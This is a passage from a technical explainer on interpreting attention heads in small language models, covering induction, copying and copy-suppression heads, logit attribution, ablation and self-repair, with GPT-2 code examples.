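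To compute the scores, put a start token at position 0, then a block of $n$ random tokens, then the same block again. For a position $i$ in the second copy, the same token occurred at $i-n$, and the token after it is at $i-n+1$:

$$\text{previous} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-1}, \qquad \text{duplicate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n}, \qquad \text{induction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

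All three lie between 0 and 1. With blocks of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would have an induction score of about 0.01. This code computes the scores for every head in GPT-2 small:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "openai-community/gpt2", attn_implementation="eager").eval()
n = 50
block = torch.randint(1000, 40000, (10, n))    # 10 random blocks
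start = torch.full((10, 1), 50256)             # end-of-text token
tokens = torch.cat([start, block, block], dim=1)
with torch.no_grad():
    attentions = model(tokens, output_attentions=True).attentions

for layer, A in enumerate(attentions):         # A[prompt, head, i, j]
    prev = A.diagonal(-1, 2, 3).mean((0, 2))
    dup = A.diagonal(-n, 2, 3)[..., 1:].mean((0, 2))
    ind = A.diagonal(1 - n, 2, 3)[..., 2:].mean((0, 2))
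    print(layer, prev, dup, ind)
```

The slices `1:` and `2:` drop entries from the first copy, where there is no earlier block to match.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) introduced the induction score in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where they call it the prefix-matching score. They used random tokens because a head reading ordinary text might attend to a word only since it would plausibly come next. They also required an induction head to copy, meaning its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. In practice the scores form a continuum, so any cutoff for calling a head an induction head is somewhat arbitrary.

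*Some common confusion about induction heads* contrasts this behavioural definition with a mechanistic one, which defines an induction head as one part of a specific two-head circuit. A head can meet one definition without anyone having checked the other. The post describes prefix matching as attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is what the duplicate-token score measures. The induction score measures attention to the token after that copy.

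The *transformer_lens.head_detector* module has ready-made functions for the same three types, which compare a head's attention pattern with an ideal one. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), a test report that reproduces the source code, shows that the module still imports HookedTransformer, the class that the maintainers plan to remove, so the module may well stop working before the dozen lines above do.

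### How induction works

An induction head at the second "fox" has to attend to "lamp", but the word "lamp" itself has no connection with "fox". Elhage and colleagues worked out how two-layer models without MLPs do this. A previous-token head in the first layer copies each token's identity one position to the right, so the residual stream at "lamp" also records that the previous token was "fox". The induction head in the second layer computes its keys from this added information and its queries from the current token, so the attention score is high where the two match.

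To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each word has its own coordinate. The query at the second "fox" is 4 in the "fox" coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and each key is 1 in the coordinate of the previous token. The example omits the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$.

| Position | Token | Previous token, as written by the earlier head | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | 0 | 0.017 |
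| 1 | fox | start | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | lamp | fox | 4 | 0.932 |
| 3 | rain | lamp | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | fox | rain | 0 | 0.017 |

The weight at position 2 is $e^4 / (e^4 + 4) \approx 0.932$. If the head's value and output matrices add 5 to the logit of any token that gets its full attention, "lamp" gains about 4.7 and "fox", which occurs twice, gains about 0.17, so the model predicts "lamp".

Without the previous-token head, all five scores are 0 and every weight is 0.2. The induction head then adds 1 to the logit of "lamp" and 2 to the logit of "fox", so the wrong word now gains more. The previous-token head doesn't directly raise the logit of "lamp", but the prediction depends on that head. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output goes into another head's keys.

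Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in his own two-layer models and published the results alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced each head's attention scores with an idealised version and measured how much of the loss difference between keeping and removing the head this recovered. Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% for the previous-token head. For the induction head, attending to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens added another 10%. Saanum (2025) reports a similar refinement in some induction heads. When a token has occurred several times, these heads use what came before each occurrence to attend to the one that best predicts the next token.

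GPT-2 can also do induction another way, because it adds position vectors to the residual stream. A duplicate-token head copies the position of the earlier "fox" to the later one, and the induction head's query then targets the position just after the earlier "fox". Pythia, Gemma and Qwen can't use this mechanism because they don't add position vectors to the stream. An induction score alone doesn't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

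Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and found that induction heads formed abruptly and early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of this ability. Removing heads gave them causal evidence for this in small models, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

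### Reading a head's weights

Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, and the head's output depends on the value and output matrices only through theirs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \,(W_Q W_K^\top)\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j \,(W_V W_O)$$

The query-key matrix $W_Q W_K^\top$ determines where the head attends, and the value-output matrix $W_V W_O$ determines what it writes. Multiplying the value-output matrix by the embedding matrix $W_E$ on the left and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ on the right shows the head's effect in terms of tokens. Each row of the product corresponds to a token the head might attend to, and shows how much full attention to that token would raise or lower the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For GPT-2, the product has about 2.5 billion entries.

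In one-layer models without MLPs, such tables account for everything a head does. Elhage and colleagues used them to find mistakes that the models make. One matrix determines when a head attends to "keep", and a separate one determines which words "keep" then promotes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

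Most of the heads in their one-layer model copied, so they wanted a single number for copying. They used the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the table. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, which gives the score

$$\text{copying score} = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a random matrix should score around 0. By this measure, 10 of the model's 12 heads copied to a significant degree. Computing the score doesn't require building the large table, because the table has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_O W_U W_E W_V$, which is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2 small.

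A high score isn't proof of copying, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so its copying score is 1, even though attending to B lowers B's own logit by 1. The score measures copying on average over the vocabulary, so a researcher who cares about particular words should look up their entries in the matrix.

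Two further problems arise in real models. First, the table is computed as if the head's input were a bare token embedding, but a head in layer 9 reads a residual stream to which nine earlier layers have added, so the table may miss most of what the head does. Second, in models that encode position by rotation, such as Pythia, Gemma and Qwen, the query-key matrix has a rotation in the middle that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so there is a different matrix for each distance. The rotation doesn't affect the value-output matrix.

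### Direct logit attribution

The weights show what a head could write. To find out how much its actual output on a prompt contributes to the prediction, researchers use direct logit attribution. Because the final residual stream is a sum of contributions, the logit difference splits into a sum as well, apart from one complication: the normalisation before the unembedding divides by a number $\sigma$ that depends on the whole stream. The method freezes $\sigma$ at its value from the unedited run. For head $h$ at the last position of the running example:

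$$\text{attribution}_h = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\bar{o}^h \odot \gamma\right) \cdot \left(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}\right)$$

Here $o^h = z^h W_O^h$ is the head's output, and the bar means subtracting the average of its entries (Gemma and Qwen omit this step). The vector $\gamma$ is the normalisation's learned scale, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the unembedding vectors of the two names. The attributions of all the components, plus a constant from the normalisation's bias, add up exactly to the logit difference.

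Freezing $\sigma$ can hide a head's effect. In the earlier toy example, two heads write (3, 3) and (1, −1), and (1, −1) is the direction that separates Mary from John. Suppose the stream contains nothing else and the model divides it by its root mean square, $\sigma$. The total is (4, 2), so $\sigma$ is about 3.16. The attributions are 0 for the first head and 2 / 3.16 ≈ 0.63 for the second, which sum to the logit difference of 0.63. If we delete the first head, the stream becomes (1, −1), $\sigma$ falls to 1, and the logit difference rises to 2. The first head therefore lowered the difference by 1.37, despite its attribution of 0. In a model with 144 heads, one head usually makes up only a small part of the stream, so the error is much smaller.

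Gemma 2 applies an extra normalisation after attention, so its attributions need a second frozen value for each layer. It also caps the final logits, so the attributions add up to the logit difference before the cap, not after it.

Attribution also measures only a head's direct effect on the prediction. The previous-token head in the fox example has an attribution near zero because it affects the prediction only through another head's keys. A later component may also erase what a head wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of heads that attend mainly to the current token and write the negative of what is already there. Attribution would assign a positive score to the head that wrote the information and an equal negative score to the head that erased it, even though their outputs cancel.

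### Types of head in small models

Researchers have used these methods to catalogue heads in many models. The table gives examples from GPT-2 small, mostly from Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object task.

| Type | Attends to | What it writes | Examples | Usual depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | earlier copies of the current token | that the token is a repeat, and where it occurred | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | first layers |
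| Previous-token | the token just before | that token's identity | 2.2, 4.11 | early layers |
| Induction | the token after an earlier copy | a higher logit for that token | 5.5, 6.9 | middle layers onward |
| Successor | a number, weekday or month | a higher logit for the next in the series | 9.1 | late layers |
| Copy-suppression | an earlier token the model is about to predict | a lower logit for that token | 10.7 | late layers |
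| First-token | position 0 | very little | many heads | most layers |

**Duplicate-token heads** only need to compare each token with earlier ones, so they can work in the first layer. *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* identifies three of these heads in that layer and traces which neurons in the first MLP depend on them.

Induction heads must be in a later layer than the heads they depend on, but their depth varies. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, they formed in the last layer. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half. Tom Lieberum used the behavioural definition to search GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onward.

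**Successor heads** turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "3" into "4". Gould and colleagues found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters (*Successor Heads*, 2023). They identified the heads from weights, by checking how often the value-output table gives a token's successor a higher logit than the alternatives. The copying score would have missed these heads, because if each weekday raises only the next day's logit, no day raises its own and the eigenvalues sum to 0.

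**Copy-suppression heads** can look like failed copying heads. Wang and colleagues noticed that head 10.7 attends to the correct name and then lowers its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues explained why in *Copy Suppression* (2023). After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and reduces its logit, which makes "war" more likely. They estimated that copy suppression accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

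**First-token heads** are mostly heads of other types when they have no match. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere, and models learn to use the first token, often called an attention sink. Elhage and colleagues found that value vectors at such resting positions are small, so they recommend multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value vector. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while the remaining weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much.

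Hugging Face's tokenizer for GPT-2 adds no start token, so "When" is at position 0 in the running example and will receive a lot of attention unrelated to its meaning. HookedTransformer adds a start token by default, so the same prompt can produce rather different heat maps in the two libraries.

### Explaining attention through features

Scores and weight tables work with tokens, but heads in the middle of a model often match on something more abstract. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic for finding out what. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "this is a first name". If feature $f$ has direction $d_f$ and strength $a_f(i)$ at position $i$,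 the attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}} \sum_{f,\,g} a_f(i)\, a_g(j)\; d_f\, W_Q W_K^\top\, d_g^\top \;+\; \text{terms for biases and error}$$

Each term is a query-key attribution. In the fox example, the whole score of 4 comes from one pair, "the current token is fox" at the query and "the previous token was fox" at the key. As in direct logit attribution, a normalisation step is nonlinear, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation.

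Kamath and colleagues studied how attention heads help Claude 3.5 Haiku repeat a name. Their prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence after the word "Aunt", which the model follows with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to it partly by matching on the previous token, partly through a general tendency to attend to names, and partly through a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed that feature in the keys of those heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. This confirms that the feature mattered, though they had to edit roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect.

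This result is partly consistent with the older account of induction. A previous-token step still marks "Sally" as following "Aunt", but the match involves several kinds of features at once. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", a match on "Mary" and a match on aunt names added separately to the score.

The method explains scores before the softmax, so a list of feature pairs for one token won't show whether a head attended to it because every alternative scored lower. The method also requires a trained autoencoder at each layer studied. Public autoencoders exist for GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b, but for many small models someone would have to train them first.

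### When a label stops fitting

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for browsing what a head does over a wide range of text. A version is available for Gemma 3 1B, though the paper's case studies use Claude 3.5 Haiku. In several of those studies, a head's earlier label turned out to be incomplete.

One early-layer head was known to help count line widths by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, for example from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". These three uses formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, so they are probably separate functions. The label "years" was still too broad. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to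 1986, a limit that neither the example texts nor the feature pairs had suggested.

Another head was known for choosing the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. Luger and colleagues think it copies whatever the context has marked as relevant, but they aren't sure and don't have a description precise enough to test.

Induction scores similarly underrate heads that match related tokens, because they count only exact repeats. One head in Haiku attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". It treats the rhyme as a match and copies the line break, so it does induction on sounds. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". Luger and colleagues find that the exact-repeat score works best in early layers, where literal copying is more common.

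The text may not show what a head attends to. In a passage about Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") with a weight of 0.87 to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head seems to attend between things that don't belong together. In simple made-up sentences listing cities, the country's name attended most to the one foreign city in 98% of 185 cases. On ordinary text the same rule explained only some of what the head did, so a label that is accurate on made-up prompts can still cover only a small part of a head's behavior.

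### Does attention explain behaviour?

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions predates most of this work on transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered. They could also replace a classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights go with the same output, neither can be the reason for it.

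Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They pointed out that the replacement weights were tailored to each input and that no trained model had to produce them. When they trained whole models to predict similarly with different attention, the results depended on the dataset, and the original weights usually carried information that the substitutes lacked. They also argued that a plausible explanation needn't be the only possible one.

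Elhage and colleagues took a middle position for transformers. If a head acts alone, its attention pattern and value-output matrix together explain its effect on the logits. Patterns become misleading when heads feed into one another. An induction head's pattern shows which token the model is about to copy, but not that a previous-token head determined which token that would be. The previous-token head's pattern alone doesn't show what the head is for.

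They also noticed a weakness in using gradients as the standard of comparison. A softmax weight $A$ changes with its own score at the rate $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only 0.06 when it is 0.932, as in the fox example. As the weight rises above 0.5, the token's key therefore looks less important when measured by gradients, even though the head is attending to it more. Some of the disagreement that Jain and Wallace measured could come from the gradients.

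Jain and Wallace's warning applies to heads in small language models when someone reads a heat map as a ranking of which words mattered. It applies less to the narrower claim that the attention weights show where a head's output came from, since that follows from the formula for $z$. In the running example, a head that attends to "Mary" and has a high copying score and a large positive attribution very probably raises the "Mary" logit directly. How much the logit difference would change without that head is still unknown, because later layers would receive a different input and might compensate.

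## Evidence from switching off, rescaling and redirecting heads

A researcher can switch off a head, change its output, or change where it attends, then let the model finish the run to see how later layers respond. None of these interventions needs a second prompt that matches the first token by token, so they work on any text.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation replaces a head's output $z$ with a value that doesn't come from the current prompt. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, usually one drawn at random. (If the researcher instead chooses a text that differs from the prompt in one fact, this is noising, a form of activation patching.)

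The choice of ablation method can change which head looks most important. Suppose three heads push the prediction toward "Mary" over "John" in the running example. Head A pushes toward Mary in every sentence, head B pushes toward whichever name is correct, and head C pushes toward Mary only in sentences about a store, which make up 4% of the dataset. For resample ablation, the other text is the same sentence with Mary as the giver. The numbers are invented and measure each head's push in logits.

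| Head | This prompt | Dataset average | Other text | Drop, zero ablation | Drop, mean ablation | Drop, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0 |

Each of the three ablation methods ranks a different head first. Zero ablation removes a head's entire output, so head A looks most important even though its output doesn't depend on the sentence. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output, which puts head C first. Resample ablation with this particular text preserves whatever the two sentences share, including the store, so only head B, which tracks who should get the drink, still has an effect.

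Mean ablation also depends on the dataset. If every sentence were about a store, head C's average would be 2.5 and mean ablation would show no effect. Resample ablation with many random texts, instead of the one chosen here, would on average give the same drops as mean ablation, because this example only adds and subtracts. In a real model, the two methods can disagree because later layers respond nonlinearly. Resampling from a single random text also gives a noisy result.

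### Values the model never met in training

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. Part of a head's output is often nearly the same on every text, and later layers were trained with that part present. Suppose a head always writes a number $x$ between 4 and 6 along some direction, and a neuron in a later MLP outputs $\max(0, 3 - x)$. The neuron output 0 throughout training. Zeroing the head makes it output 3, which later components have never received before. Some of the measured damage then comes from this neuron and not from the loss of the head's information. Mean ablation sets $x$ to about 5, so the neuron still outputs 0.

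A head's average output can also be unnatural. If a head writes 4 on half of all texts and −4 on the rest, its mean is 0, which it never writes on any of them. Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that even a resampled output, which the head did produce on some text, can create a combination of activations that no text would produce.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts with opposite answers and one direction in the model's activations, with value $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on the second. The dose of a replacement value $v$ on the first prompt is

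$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v - m}{a - m}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The prompt's own value has a dose of 1, the other prompt's value −1, and the midpoint 0. If the activation is 5 on one prompt and 3 on the other, zeroing it is a dose of (0 − 4) / (5 − 4) = −4, well outside the range between the two prompts. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded roughly linearly to doses between −1 and 1 but levelled off at more extreme doses. An effect measured at −4 is therefore a poor guide to what the head does in normal use.

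Zeroing also tends to reduce the norm of the residual stream, which changes the final normalisation. Rushing and Nanda measured this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation factor on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%. Dividing by a smaller factor amplifies everything else in the stream. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation factor at its original value.

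### Early pruning studies

Early researchers removed heads mostly to find out how many a model could do without. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita et al., 2019) pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard translation score. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) switched heads off without retraining and found that some layers could work with a single head.

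These results show that a model can maintain its average quality after losing many heads, but those heads may still have contributed to its output. A head that matters in one sentence in a thousand hardly affects an average, and other heads may compensate for a missing one.

### Which heads learn from examples in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. If so, removing them should stop a model from learning a task from examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd and colleagues, 2023) identifies a different set of heads. Given a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the outputs of a few heads seem to encode the task, which here is giving the opposite. The sum of those heads' average outputs is called a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model do the task without useful examples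 in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They found induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens. To find function-vector heads, they followed Todd and colleagues' procedure:

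1. Save a head's average output over many prompts for one task, each with 10 worked examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in those examples, so that "hot" might go with "small", which leaves the model with nothing to learn from.
3. Put the saved average into the head on the shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

If the probability of "slow" rises from 5% to 25%, for instance, the head scores 0.20 on that prompt. A head's final score is its average over prompts and tasks.

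Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores were related, since function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing induction heads could therefore do damage only because some of them also carry function vectors. To separate the two effects, they repeated the ablations of each kind of head while leaving the top 2% of the other kind intact.

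The experiments used mean ablation on between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, with random heads as a baseline. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that had not been used to select heads, with 100 prompts per task. Removing function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy, even with the top induction heads protected. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads with the top function-vector heads protected lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. The pattern also held with zero ablation and with a "random ablation" that inserted another head's output.

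Much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues' conclusion comes from their measure, which is the difference in loss between an early and a late token in ordinary text. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, the order reversed in models above 345 million parameters, and removing induction heads had the larger effect. Induction heads may well help a model use a long document but not be what it needs to learn a task from 10 examples.

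The comparison favors function-vector heads, because the function-vector score selects heads for their effect on answers to few-shot tasks, while the induction score selects heads for where they attend. Using separate tasks for evaluation reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The result is also weakest for the smallest models. In Pythia-70M, both kinds of head had similar effects. That model has only 48 heads, so protecting the top 2% protects a single head and hardly separates the two groups.

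In the Pythia checkpoints, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suspect that learning induction helps models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism, but they did not block induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads would still form.

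### Self-repair

When a researcher removes a head, later components often change in a way that restores part of its effect. Researchers call this self-repair. Measuring it takes two numbers: the head's direct effect, which is its attribution with everything else held fixed, and its total effect, which is the actual change in the output when later layers recompute. Rushing and Nanda define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

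where $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 2 to a logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of a whole attention layer at the last token with its output on other prompts. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model compensated in this way even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off activations during training.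 Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the reason models learn such backups.

The 70% figure is for entire attention layers at certain depths, so it can't be used to correct results for single heads. Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time on ordinary text in several model families and found that self-repair varied greatly, even for the same head on different tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after they ablated a head that had been increasing it.

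#### Causes of self-repair

Some self-repair needs no compensating component at all. If $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the final normalisation factors before and after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they regard this as a rough indication. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. The difference may be partly due to their measure, the gap between the logits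 of true and false answers. Normalisation multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it changes a gap less than it changes one large logit. If the gap is 3.56 and the head contributes 0.5 of it, the same factor of 1.02 gives a change of 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44, close to the full loss.

Self-repair can also occur because a later component was already cancelling part of the head's output. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary", and a later component subtracts half of whatever the head wrote, for a net effect of 1. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 1, not 2. By the definition above, self-repair is 1, although no component replaced the head's contribution. Copy-suppression heads behave like this, and Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that do too.

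Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains self-repair in general. They tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false statements. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded in proportion to the dose, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads within reach also responded in proportion, all opposing the signal. A backup that switched on only when the original signal failed would stay flat as the dose fell from 1, and start to rise only once the signal was weak enough. For most of the components they tested, the evidence fits a standing counterweight better than a backup, but 13 of the 81 directions and three of the ten heads didn't pass the test for a proportional response.

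Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into weaker copy suppression, changes in all other components, and normalisation. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name in the indirect-object task. When they zeroed ten such heads in GPT-2 XL, self-repair amounted to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalisation. The other components include any MLP that opposed the zeroed heads, so we can't tell from their 0.51 logits whether true backups exist.

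Their comparison across model sizes matters more for work on small models. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the logit difference, the rest of Pythia-410M made up for all of this and left the logit difference about 0.05 higher than before. In Pythia-12B, about 0.38 of the 0.5 stayed lost. The smaller model's copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits, against 0.2 in the larger one, so there is more suppression to release. In this task at least, ablation is more likely to make an important head look unimportant in small models than in large ones.

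#### Finding heads that self-repair hides

An ablation sweep can miss both a main head and its backup. The backup compensates when the main head is ablated and does little otherwise, so both heads look weak. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the pair to an OR gate, in which either input is enough. They add that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablating a strong head tends to still have a noticeable effect.

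*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that ablating heads one at a time can be a poor way to find backup heads. It ranks 141 heads in GPT-2 small, eight of which are known backups on the indirect-object task. When heads were ranked by the effect of ablating each one alone, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. This rose to 94% when heads were ranked by how much their importance grew after the three main heads were removed.

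Removing every pair of GPT-2 small's heads would take 10,296 runs per prompt, but a second sweep with three known heads already off takes only 141. The second sweep is practical, though it requires a good guess about which heads to remove first. Reporting direct and total effects side by side also helps, because a head with a large direct effect and a small total effect needs a closer look before anyone calls it unimportant.

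### Rescaling a head or adding a vector

Multiplying $z$ by a number $\alpha$ gives a range of interventions in place of a single on–off test. A value of 0 is zero ablation, 1 changes nothing, 2 doubles the output and −1 reverses it. Plain multiplication also rescales the constant part of the output, which we can avoid by scaling around the mean:

$$z' = \bar z + \alpha\,(z - \bar z)$$

For head A in the first table, doubling the output directly raises its push from 3 to 6, but doubling around the mean leaves it at 3 because its output is the same for every prompt. Trying several values of $\alpha$ also shows whether the effect grows steadily. If the logit difference barely changes as $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.25 and then collapses at 0, the result at 0 probably depends on an unusual activation.

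Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used way of adding to a head's output in *Inference-Time Intervention*. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the head's output, and selected the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. While the model generated text, they changed each selected head's output at every step:

$$z' = z + \alpha\,\sigma_\theta\,\theta$$

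Here $\theta$ is a direction associated with true answers, $\sigma_\theta$ is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the intervention raised the share of truthful answers from the model Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger interventions made answers less helpful. A successful edit shows that the direction can influence answers, but the unedited model may not use it to produce them.

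Yin and Steinhardt later tested the related method of adding function vectors. They summed the average outputs of the top 2% of function-vector heads and, on prompts with shuffled answers, added the result to the residual stream a third of the way through the model. In most of their 12 models, though not in Pythia-2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy the model had on intact prompts. As a control, they added vectors built from random heads to separate the effect of the task vector from the effect of adding any vector.

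Added vectors often have to be very large to change a model's output. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible reason in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. Larger contributions also drew larger corrections, so the next layer may cancel part of an added vector. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so the vector strength needed there may not predict the strength needed in other families.

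### Redirecting a head's attention

Overwriting attention weights changes where a head gets its information without changing the value vectors. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses a mild version that gives every visible token the same weight. At the last position of the 14-token running example, each token would get a weight of 1/14. The head still writes an average of real value vectors, but it can no longer weight some tokens more than others.

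The opposite extreme is to put all the weight on one token. The weighted average is then that token's value vector, so a hook can write this vector into $z$ without changing the attention weights. The following code continues the earlier example for head 9.6 in GPT-2 small and makes the final "to" attend only to the first "John", at position 3.

```python
attn = model.transformer.h[9].attn
vals = slice(2 * 768 + 6 * 64, 2 * 768 + 7 * 64)   # head 6's values

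def keep_values(module, args, out):
    saved["v"] = out[..., vals].clone()

def redirect(module, args):
    z = args[0].clone()
    z[:, -1, cols] = saved["v"][:, 3]
    return (z,)

handle = attn.c_attn.register_forward_hook(keep_values)
try:
    logits = run("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", redirect)
finally:
    handle.remove()
```

If the head copies whichever name it attends to, the logit difference should fall. In a model with grouped-query attention, the first hook has to save the value vector of the head's group.

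#### The router-head study

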